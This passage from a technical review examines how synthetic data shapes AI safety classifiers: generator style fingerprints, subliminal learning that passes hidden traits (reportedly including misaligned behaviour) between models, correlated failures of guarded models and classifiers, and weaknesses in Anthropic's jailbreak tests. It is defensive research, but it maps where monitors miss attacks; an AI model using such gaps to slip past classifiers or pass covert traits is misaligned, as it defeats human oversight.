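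The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to spot them. Here language models fill both roles. A generator receives real, harmless user queries and a written rule, and writes queries that break the rule. A discriminator then sees one real and one generated query, judges from their language which is generated, and explains its choice. A third model uses these explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, so that the next batch has fewer of the features that revealed the previous batch as generated. The cycle ends after a fixed number of rounds or when further changes bring little improvement.

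In this data, every generated query is harmful and every real one is harmless, so a classifier might learn to treat machine authorship as a sign of harm. When the team also let the system improve the discriminator's instructions, the instructions changed within one round from comparing language patterns to identifying "safe" and "harmful" queries. The discriminator had started using the reverse shortcut, treating harm as a sign of machine authorship. Lakara and colleagues therefore kept its instructions fixed and improved only the generator's.

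They trained one copy of a small model, Gemma-3-1B, on the finished data and another on data from a single pass through the generator, without the discriminator's feedback. They tested both copies on sets of real queries that people had labelled, and scored each copy by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless queries.

| Task | Test queries that break the rule | Macro F1, single pass | Macro F1, full method |
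|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 114 of 581 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Off-topic questions | 46 of 200 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

A classifier that called every query on-topic would have a macro F1 of about 0.44 on the second task. The single-pass version had a macro F1 of 0.45 and an accuracy of 73%, which implies that it caught only about two of the 46 off-topic questions. This matches the worked example's prediction that a classifier that has learned the generator's style will let through nearly all human writing. The full method caught about 22 of the 46, but it also blocked about 24 of the 154 acceptable questions.

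The single-pass data worked much better for prompt injection, perhaps because an attempt to override instructions usually has distinctive content. An off-topic question can look like any other question, so style has more influence on the classifier.

These results don't prove that the fingerprint was the cause. Rewriting the generator's instructions may have changed the subjects it wrote about, and the first batch of off-topic questions may have covered too few subjects. Lakara and colleagues don't report how often the discriminator could still recognise the final data, so it isn't clear how much of the fingerprint the method removed. The method can remove only what the discriminator detects, and a classifier may find statistical traces across thousands of texts that a language model wouldn't mention when comparing two.

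### Real posts and their rewrites

The best evidence that style makes little difference is a paired comparison in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026). Chu, Qu and colleagues studied what language models do when a user asks them to translate, summarise or otherwise work on harmful text. Most of the harmful text came from a model, so they checked whether real text would have given different results.

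Researchers took 200 posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, that OpenAI's moderation service had labelled harmful, and had models without safety training rewrite them. The service still labelled 184 of the rewrites harmful. The researchers then gave these 184 rewrites and their originals to nine language models and counted how many of nine tasks, on average, produced a harmful response.

GPT-4 Turbo produced an average of 1.900 harmful responses per real post and 1.922 per rewrite. The figures were 4.905 and 4.972 for Qwen3, and 3.181 and 3.095 for Gemini 3 Pro. The two averages differed by less than 3% for every model, and neither was consistently higher. Chu and colleagues report no significant differences but don't name a statistical test.

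The result suggests that general-purpose models respond to the meaning of harmful text much more than to its author's style. This is somewhat reassuring, because developers build safety classifiers from such models. But Chu and colleagues didn't train a classifier. The danger is that a model will learn to treat a formal tone as a sign of harm when it is trained on data in which the two go together, and a general-purpose model hasn't had that training.

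The study also excluded some of the most relevant cases, the 16 of 200 rewrites (8%) that lost their harmful label. The rewriting models may have softened those posts, or the moderation service may have reacted to a change of style while the meaning stayed the same. Someone would have to read the 16 posts to find out. Rewriting is also a weak test of a fingerprint, because a rewrite keeps much of the original's subject and structure, whereas a generator working from a constitution supplies everything itself.

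The same pairs could test a classifier. The average of $f(x_i') - f(x_i)$ over many pairs estimates how much the generator's style alone changes the score, where $f$ is the classifier's log-odds for a text, $x_i$ is a human-written text and $x_i'$ is a rewrite with the same meaning. The pairs should include both harmless and harmful texts, and people should check that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. In the worked example, the difference would be 4.39, from −2.20 to +2.20.

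A developer can also look for the problem before training the classifier, by training a simple model to predict the labels from style alone (sentence length, punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of"). If the labels are balanced, accuracy well above 50% would mean that style reveals the label. Some of that link may be genuine, since people who want something harmful may write differently. The developer would therefore need to run the same check on human-written texts before deciding how much of the link to remove.

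## Whether a shared base model adds common errors

A developer can read generated texts for wrong labels, missing subjects and telltale style, but reading won't reveal anything that passes from one model to another without showing in the text. Experiments since 2025 have produced this kind of transmission, most reliably between copies of the same model. A simpler risk is that two models built on the same base model will both fail to recognise the same disguised request.

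### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported the hidden transmission in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design. They instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply containing anything but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count how many answers mention cats.

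The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on one million lists from another copy that favored cats. Afterward, it named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings.

The effect is not limited to animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher was a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. It answered a set of general instructions, and a student built from the same model trained on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points, while a control student, trained on answers from an ordinary copy, stayed at 26.6%. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that researchers have also transmitted attitudes to politicians and misaligned behaviour in this way.

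### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student sharing the same starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the theory in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Under suitable conditions, training a student on the outputs of a teacher with the same starting weights moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher.

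A simplified version of the argument needs only one training step. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\delta$ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On an input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each weight. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. The change in its weights is

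$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever $x$ is about. If $\delta$ affects the model's number lists at all, imitating them moves the student partly along $\delta$, which also contains the love of cats. The product may be tiny, so the argument doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear. The argument also fails when the student starts from different weights. The same weight has a different function in another model, so the change that made the teacher love cats has no counterpart there.

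In many of these experiments an instruction creates the trait, so the teacher's weights never change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extends the explanation to this case. The instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and the student learns to produce a similar vector. Traits that researchers couldn't induce by adding such a vector didn't pass to students either.

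Researchers disagree about which part of the data carries the signal. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a small number of positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and hiding those positions from the student mostly stopped the transfer. Tang and colleagues built artificial lists that matched only how often the biased teacher chose each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

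### Is it an artefact?

Nief and colleagues think the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small added matrix. The matrix's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. In their experiments with Qwen, each preference transferred most strongly at some intermediate rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and did not transfer when they trained all the weights.

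The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with its usual system prompt but only 12.9% without it. The paper concludes that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel.

Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model after training all its weights with plain gradient descent, so low-rank training can't be the whole explanation. But their model had only 160 million parameters, while those Nief and colleagues tested had several billion, and each result may hold for models of the size tested.

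Another experiment suggests that a dataset can carry a trait even when the student does not pick it up. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that made a dataset most probable under the original model. This identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts, and it also recovered the trait from some datasets that had left the student unchanged. When they altered the student's training, for example by adjusting only its table of token representations, the preference appeared in models that had shown no sign of it. A null result from one training recipe is therefore weak evidence that another recipe is safe.

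Testing a student only for its teacher's exact trait can also miss changes in related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 related traits, such as colours or cities, and measured how much more probable each of the 30 answers became for the student. A student whose teacher favoured emerald could gain more on green than on emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. All the teacher-student pairs started from the same model. If a generator's leniency about one kind of harm transferred in this way, the classifier might be lenient about a related kind.

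### Transfer between different models

Most experiments with numbers find little or no transfer between models from different developers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. The letter-counting skill in *Beyond Owls* didn't transfer to a Nemotron student, which scored 9.5% versus 9.3% for its control.

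*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports a small effect. After training on the same million lists that strongly affected Qwen, a Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, though shorter experiments showed the same gap between Qwen and Llama.

In the most systematic comparison, Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student models had in common and counted the students that preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did.

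| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: neither starting weights nor training corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
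| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone doesn't explain even the last row, which contains 774 such students. Noise would produce more than 229 only 5% of the time. But the gains in the right-hand column leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so typical transfer between different models was smaller than the column shows. The effect therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is far stronger when the models share everything.

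Safety data is ordinary text, for which results are less reassuring. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which preferences passed between model families through natural language. Sentences can carry a trait in their meaning as well as in their statistics, and a filter for explicit mentions may miss hints. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tried to rule out transfer through meaning by having the teacher paraphrase existing texts faithfully. Two of its five traits still passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not detectably. The study didn't test students from other families, but its setting is the closest to Anthropic's pipeline, where a language model paraphrases the training texts.

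### How close a safety classifier comes to these experiments

Claude 3.5 models wrote Anthropic's early training data, and the company fine-tuned some of its classifiers from Claude 3.5 models. The generators and classifiers may not have shared starting weights, because one family can include models of several sizes. When Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models of different sizes, only 18% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 1.9 points. The strong version of the effect would need a generator and a classifier built from the same model, such as two versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether it ever used such a pair.

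The student in a subliminal-learning experiment learns to reproduce the teacher's text, whereas a classifier learns to label text. Anthropic's output classifier is the closest to these experiments because its training loss also includes next-token prediction. This term trains the classifier to imitate its training text, most of which the generator wrote, so it is the most plausible route for a hidden trait to pass from the generator to the classifier. A developer could remove this route by computing the next-token term on other text, such as human writing.

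The probe in the 2026 system has no such route, because training it adjusts only the small set of weights that reads the guarded model's activations and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

Classifier data is also more mixed, since it includes contractors' text, translations and jailbreak templates, and the generator writes under many different instructions. Mixing may dilute a hidden signal without removing it. Hu and colleagues mixed number lists from a biased teacher with unrelated data, and their method still identified the trait whenever the mixture changed the student's behaviour.

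It is also unclear which trait a generator would pass on. A classifier that absorbed a helpful-only model's unusual willingness to comply might become more lenient, but complying with a request is different from judging one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) makes a related point about the animal experiments. When a teacher model prefers owls and its student starts naming owls, researchers can't tell whether the student has acquired the preference or only the concept. A classifier that only absorbed the concept of harm more strongly would not perform worse as a result.

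### What labels can carry

The nearest experiment with labels instead of imitation is Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. They had a neutral student, a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, write five continuations for each list of numbers. A second copy of the same model acted as judge. For each continuation $c$, they calculated how much likelier it became when the judge had an instruction to love a certain animal:

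$$\Delta s(c) = \log p_{\text{loves}}(c) - \log p_{\text{neutral}}(c)$$

The continuation with the highest value became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. Training the student to favour the preferred answers increased its preference for the judge's animal, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers decreased that preference. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas, and in some cases a second round of judging and training strengthened the effect.

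The student wrote all the text here, so the judge's only influence was choosing between answers. That makes the result harder to dismiss than if the teacher had written the data. But the judge's choices were unusually fine-grained because they came from exact probabilities. Magistrali and colleagues made only preliminary tests of a judge that states its preference in words.

When texts are labeled by construction, a judge doesn't choose which ones to include, but filtering out refusals still selects texts. Hu and colleagues describe a method that creates hidden effects just by selecting examples from real data. But that method picks the examples that best agree with a secret prompt, which is far more deliberate than removing refusals.

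Models also pass on ordinary knowledge and mistakes through labels. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points on average. They gained more when the two models had initially made different mistakes. Differences in accuracy explained part of this pattern, but a weaker correlation between the similarity of the models' mistakes and the gains remained after the team controlled for them ($r = -0.35$).

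The students scored 71.9% on questions that the small model got wrong but the large one could get right after training on correct labels, so they didn't simply copy their teachers' errors. This suggests that a classifier can overcome some bad labels if its starting model doesn't share the labeller's mistakes. The strongest argument for taking the labels and the starting model from different families is that a classifier loses this advantage when its starting model shares those mistakes.

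There seems to be no published test of subliminal learning in a safety classifier. A developer could test for it by giving the generator a lenient view of fake customer reviews, having it write training data on every subject except reviews, and training two classifiers on that data, one built from the generator's base model and one from another company's. If only the first became more lenient about fake reviews than a matched control, the shared base model would be the likely cause. A broader experiment would pair each of several generators with each of several base models.

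### When the model and the classifier fail together

Hidden traits aside, the practical question is how often a harmful request gets past both the guarded model's own training and the classifier. Let $p$ be the share of harmful requests that the guarded model answers, $q$ the classifier's miss rate on the same requests, and $r$ the correlation between the two failures. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rearranging gives the joint failure rate:

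$$P(\text{both fail}) = pq + r\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Suppose the guarded model fails on 5% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 10%.

| Correlation $r$ | Both fail | Out of 10,000 harmful requests | Classifier's miss rate on requests the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 50 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 115 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 246 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 377 | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these rates) | 5.0% | 500 | 100% |

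With a correlation of only 0.3, the classifier misses about half of the requests it most needs to catch, though its miss rate on a test set of harmful requests would still be 10%. A less accurate classifier can protect better if its errors are independent of the guarded model's. One that misses 20% of harmful requests with independent errors leaves a joint failure rate of 1%, while one that misses 5% with a correlation of 0.3 leaves 1.7%.

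Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

A positive correlation doesn't prove that a shared base model causes the common errors, because some requests are hard for any system. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain and 10% are cleverly disguised. The guarded model answers 1% of the plain ones and 41% of the disguised ones, and the classifier misses 5% and 55%. The overall rates are again 5% and 10%. Even if the failures are independent within each group, both barriers fail on 2.3% of requests, which gives a correlation of about 0.28. Replacing the classifier with one from another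 company wouldn't help if that one also did poorly on disguised requests. The correlation counts against a shared base model only if it is higher than it would be with an equally accurate classifier from another family.

Attackers make the problem worse because they look for requests that defeat both barriers. The formula applies to a fixed set of requests, and the joint failure rate on that set can understate how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

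### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. It uses answers from 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 on another run by Hugging Face. Pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on Helm, where random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where guessing would give 13%.

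On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company adds an estimated 6.6 percentage points to two models' agreement, and having the same architecture adds 7.6. On Helm, the same company adds only 2.2 points, while agreement rises by about 13.5 points if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer choosing among highly accurate models may therefore gain little independence by going to another company.

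Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a measure that works like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested more recent models, closer to the frontier, but on forecasting rather than safety classification. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the outcomes of 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro notes that errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3 and describes the three models as effectively "a single oracle with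 noise".

The error correlations in Spiro's study probably overstate how similar the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1, so any unpredictable outcome adds the same amount to every model's error. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The study also includes only one model from each company, so it can't measure how much more alike two models from the same company would be.

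These studies measured answers to exam questions and forecasts, not failures to recognise harm, and the same textbook error or news coverage might mislead every model on those tasks. Kim and colleagues also found highly correlated errors in ratings of job applications, but that task is hardly closer to jailbreaks. Their main measure is how often two models agree when both are wrong. It doesn't transfer to classifiers that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless", because two such classifiers always agree when both are wrong. Goel and colleagues' measure works with two options, and it would be about 0.28 in the example above, with $r = 0.3$.

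Both studies do bear directly on the model that grades the tests. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct, without access to the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. The checklist behind Anthropic's rubric grader should limit this, but it will leave out a step if the models that produced it treat that step as unimportant.

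### Evidence that a close relative can still help

The best counter-evidence comes from the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++. Cunningham and colleagues compared three classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information from a model, using only people whose attacks had never entered the training data. One classifier was the probe, which reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the guarded model. The other two were external classifiers that read the text, a small one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one built from an internal model. The team set each classifier to block 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

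Of the three, the probe depends most on the guarded model, yet it and the small classifier ranked the exchanges less alike than the two external classifiers did. Averaging the probe's score with the small classifier's also let fewer attacks through than either did alone, or than the two external classifiers did combined. These results don't fit the idea that a close relationship makes classifiers redundant, since the probe should then have added the least.

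The team chose the mixing weight for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the same exchanges used to report the results, so every combination looks slightly better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small, because the team tuned only one number per pair and equal weights did nearly as well. A larger concern is that the comparison measured how similarly the classifiers ranked the exchanges, without separating correct scores from mistakes. Two accurate classifiers should rank exchanges alike, and a noisy one would agree less with both. But noise alone wouldn't make the combination better, so the probe must supply some information that the external classifiers lack.

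That information may come more from how a probe works than from its family. The external classifiers interpret the finished text themselves, whereas the probe has access to the interpretation that the guarded model has already computed. When a user hides a request in a code that the guarded model can decipher, the model has to work out the meaning to answer, and the probe may detect that meaning in its activations. An external classifier might never decipher the code. If the guarded model misinterprets the request, the probe may miss it too, but the model is then less likely to give a useful answer.

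A separate classifier that shares the guarded model's base might have a weaker version of the same advantage, because it should understand the languages, codes and technical vocabulary that the guarded model understands. A classifier from a less capable family would make mistakes that are more independent of the guarded model's, but it might also make more of them. Anthropic's earlier comparison of three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that starting weights matter, but it didn't include another developer's model.

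All three classifiers in the probe experiment came from Anthropic and were trained on the same kind of synthetic data, so the experiment can't show how an outside classifier would compare. It also measures agreement between classifiers, whereas the correlation in the joint failure formula is between the guarded model's failure to refuse and the classifier's failure to block.

A developer could measure the correlation between the guarded model's errors and the classifier's with data it already collects. For a set of harmful requests, it would record whether the model gives a harmful answer with the classifier switched off, and whether the classifier would have blocked the exchange. It needs both records because the model never answers a request that the classifier blocks at the prompt. The developer could then run the same requests through an equally accurate classifier from another company,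 at the same false-positive rate, to see how much of the correlation comes from the shared model family and how much from requests that are difficult for every model.

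## What held-out tests measure

Comparing classifiers requires a set of harmful requests, and the result depends on where those requests come from. If a Claude model writes them, a classifier trained on Claude's text may beat another company's classifier only because its training text has the same style. Any test score depends on the source of its examples in the same way. Held-out examples are not used in training, but they may still share a generator, labels, subjects or style with the training data, and a test can't reveal a flaw that it shares with that data.

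### What each test withholds

The table ranks five kinds of test, from the one that shares most with the training data to the one that shares least.

| Test examples | What is new to the classifier | Inherited flaws it can expose | Flaws it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random part of the synthetic data | Individual texts | Memorised examples | Wrong labels, missing subjects, style shortcuts |
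| Synthetic texts under unseen transformations | Forms of wording and disguise | Dependence on the forms used in training | Wrong labels, missing subjects |
| Attacks by people whose earlier attacks never entered training | Human phrasing and tactics | A habit of treating human style as harmless | Subjects outside the assigned questions |
| Text from another company's generator | The writer and its reading of the rules | Generator fingerprints, and one generator's own gaps and misreadings | Mistakes that most language models make |
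| Real messages with human labels | Writers, subjects and labels | All of these, in principle | Kinds of harm too rare to appear in the sample |

A random split is an even weaker test when the developer has transformed the texts. If each original text has 100 variants and the developer withholds a random tenth of all variants, each test item has about 89 other variants of the same original in the training set, and the classifier can score well by recognising them. Withholding a tenth of the originals, along with all their variants, avoids this. But the test set still contains the generator's mistakes, which is why the classifier that let every fake review through had a perfect score.

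The order in the middle of the table is approximate. Human testers who work from ten assigned questions add new phrasing but stay on the same subjects. A second generator adds new subjects, though its text still reads like a language model's. Its tests also can't reveal gaps that both generators share, such as the one in hate speech among several of the *ToxiLab* models.

Tests on real messages have the least in common with the synthetic training data, but few real messages are harmful. If 1 in every 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful messages. A classifier that caught all ten could still have a miss rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To find more harmful examples, developers can search their traffic for suspicious messages and send those to human labellers, but if a classifier does the searching, the labellers never see the harmful messages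 it misses.

### How far wrong labels can move a score

There is a simple limit on how much wrong labels can distort a test. Take one set of texts and compare the classifier's verdict $f$, the generator's label $g$ and a human label $h$ on each. Let $e$ be the classifier's error rate against the generator's labels, $E$ its error rate against the human labels, and $d$ the rate at which the two sets of labels disagree. Then

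$$|E - e| \le d$$

If the classifier's label for a text differs from the human label, then either it differs from the generator's label or the generator's label differs from the human one, so $E \le e + d$. Swapping the human and generator labels in this argument gives $e \le E + d$.

With only two possible labels, the relation is exact:

$$E = e + d - 2c$$

where $c$ is the share of texts on which the generator's label is wrong and the classifier rejects it.

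Suppose a test has 2,000 texts. The classifier disagrees with the generator's labels on 40 of them (2%), and people disagree with those labels on 100 (5%). If the classifier has learned all the generator's mistakes, it is wrong on those 100 texts and on the 40 where it disagrees with the labels, which is 140 texts, or 7%. If all 40 of its disagreements fall on wrongly labelled texts, it is wrong only on the other 60, or 3%. Its true error is therefore between 3% and 7%, which is higher than the measured 2% even in the best case. Any classifier that agrees with its labels more often than people do must have reproduced some of the labels' mistakes.

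Wrong labels can distort the miss rate more than they distort the overall error. In the fake-review test, 1.5% of the labels were wrong, which hid an overall error of 1.5% and a miss rate of 2.9%.

Estimating $d$ takes few human labels. If people label a random 400 of the test texts and disagree with the generator on 20, $d$ is about 5%, give or take two points. If they disagree on none, it is probably below 0.75%. These bounds measure disagreement with a person's judgement, though, and in the study by Mishra and colleagues two people disagreed with each other on 7.4% of answers. On material like that, an error rate of 2% against one person's labels could mean a rate as high as 9.4% against the other's.

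### When the texts themselves change

The inequality holds only while the set of texts stays the same. A classifier in use reads different texts from those in the test, and this adds a separate term. If the subscripts $S$ and $R$ stand for synthetic and real texts, then

$$E_R = e_S + (E_S - e_S) + (E_R - E_S)$$

The first bracket is the effect of wrong labels, and its absolute value is at most $d$. The second is the effect of the change in the texts, which relabelling the test set can't reduce.

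Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of formal texts and 30% of informal ones. If informal texts make up 1% of the synthetic test and 40% of real messages, its error rate is about 2.3% on the test and 13.2% in use, even with perfect labels on both. A developer who knew these shares could correct the estimate by giving informal texts more weight. But a test of 2,000 texts would contain only about 20 informal ones, so the corrected figure would be very uncertain.

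### Anthropic's automated test

Sharma and colleagues ran their main automated test on the chemical-weapons system. They combined ten questions about chemical weapons with elements from published jailbreaks, attacks that Anthropic's staff found when testing earlier prototypes, and changes of form such as translation and rewording. From these combinations they set aside 5,681 attempts that used only elements absent from the training pipeline. Some were entirely new jailbreaks, and others were designed specifically to get past classifiers.

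The system with classifiers blocked over 95% of these attempts, while Claude alone blocked 14%. Sharma and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a ready-made classifier in three ways: with instructions only, with instructions to reason step by step, and with 32 examples from the training data. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run than any of these. This is good evidence that training a classifier works better than prompting a model to act as one, but every system in the comparison came from Anthropic.

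The disguises in this test were therefore new to the input classifier, but most of the rest of the test came from the same model family or the same development process.

The team kept a prompt only if a helpful-only model gave an answer that a language model judged harmful. As in its automated red teaming, it also dropped prompts that had drifted too far from the original question. These filters are useful because blocking prompts that would never have worked doesn't show much about a classifier. In a comparison on prompts from human testers, even a helpful-only model gave answers that graders counted as harmful only about 16% of the time, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions.

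A filter that keeps only attacks whose answers a judge model rates as harmful also removes any working attack whose harmful answer the judge fails to recognise. Suppose 1,000 attacks work, and 50 of them draw harmful answers that Claude models tend to rate as harmless. The filter drops those 50. If the classifier misses 40 of the other 950, its measured miss rate is 4.2%. If it also misses the 50 dropped attacks, its true miss rate is 9%.

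A language model first turned any disguised answer into plain English, and the rubric grader then compared the answer with its checklist. An attack succeeded if the answer covered at least 25% of the topics in the helpful-only answers behind that checklist and at least two distinct harmful topics. The answer also had to pass a check for refusals, and a final model had to confirm that it answered the original question. This bar is lower than in Anthropic's programme of paid human attacks, where an answer had to reach half the score of a typical helpful-only answer. The lower bar makes the classifiers look worse because more answers count as successes.

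An answer gets no credit for a harmful detail that never appeared in the helpful-only answers. That is defensible, since the classifiers exist to withhold what the model could otherwise provide, and its unrestricted answers are a natural measure of that. But checklists can also overcount successful attacks because, as Sharma and colleagues warn, they sometimes fail to separate general background from specific, usable instructions.

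The inequality applies to graders too. If the model grader and an expert disagree on 3% of answers, the true success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8% when the measured rate is 5%. Grading errors of this size can't explain a fall in successful attacks from 86% to under 5%, so the classifiers clearly helped a great deal, but the share of attacks that still succeed is much less certain.

The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives within set limits. The false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and could be at most 5% on single WildChat questions. It is unclear from the published description whether the dataset included the held-out attempts. If it did, the score overstates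 the classifiers' performance, but probably only slightly, because only two thresholds were tuned. A cleaner method would be to choose the thresholds on seven of the questions and report results on the other three.

### Old ground for the output classifier

In the scaling experiments, the output classifiers did better on the attacks with unseen transformations than on the familiar ones, which looked odd because unfamiliar material should be harder.

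Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. The transformations were new to the input classifier, but the output classifier reads only Claude's answers, and nothing made those answers different from the ones it had trained on. The new attacks also seemed more likely to make Claude's answers incoherent, which may make them look more suspicious.

For the output classifier, the test was closer to a random split of familiar material than to a test of new kinds of harm. A harder test would need new kinds of answers, such as ones written by people or collected from another company's model. It would show whether the classifier had learned to recognise harmful instructions mainly in Claude's prose.

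### Why 5,681 attempts are not 5,681 trials

All 5,681 attempts came from the same ten questions. If the classifier handles one question badly, it will probably fail on many disguised versions of it, so each further version adds less information than a new question would. Sharma and colleagues treated each attempt as independent when calculating their error bars. With 95% of attempts blocked, that method gives a margin of about ±0.6 percentage points.

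Statisticians correct for this by estimating how alike the outcomes within a group are. If there are $n$ attempts, $m$ for each question, and the correlation between outcomes on the same question is $\rho$, the attempts contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. The denominator is called the design effect.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of systems that screen text for language models, estimated a design effect of about 53 for a similar set of attacks. The set contained 8,233 harmful prompts built from ten base requests. It is therefore equivalent to about 155 independent prompts, which implies that $\rho$ is roughly 0.06.

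If the same correlation held for Anthropic's test, with about 568 attempts per question, the design effect would be about 37. The 5,681 attempts would be equivalent to about 154 independent ones, and the margin would be about ±3.4 points. Adding more disguises wouldn't narrow the margin much, because ten questions with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than about 160 independent trials. The correlation in Anthropic's data could be higher or lower, but the questions in its human red-teaming programme differed widely in difficulty.

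Even the wider margin covers only questions like these ten. An average can also hide a weak point. A classifier that let through 41% of attempts on one question and 1% on each of the other nine would average 5%. Sharma and colleagues report that no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. That is reassuring about attacks that work on every question, but many attacks could still work on one of them.

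### A low validation loss can mislead

The 2025 study of low-compute monitors by Cunningham and colleagues directly compares an easy held-out test with a harder one. The team built its classifiers and probes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, which came from the same company as the Claude 3.5 models that wrote the training prompts, but from an earlier generation.

About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were transformed versions of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, and some of the transformations were new. The other 2,500 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's prototype. The team scored each classifier by the share of harmful prompts it caught, averaged over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with equal weight on each tenfold increase in the rate. This avoids choosing a threshold on the test data.

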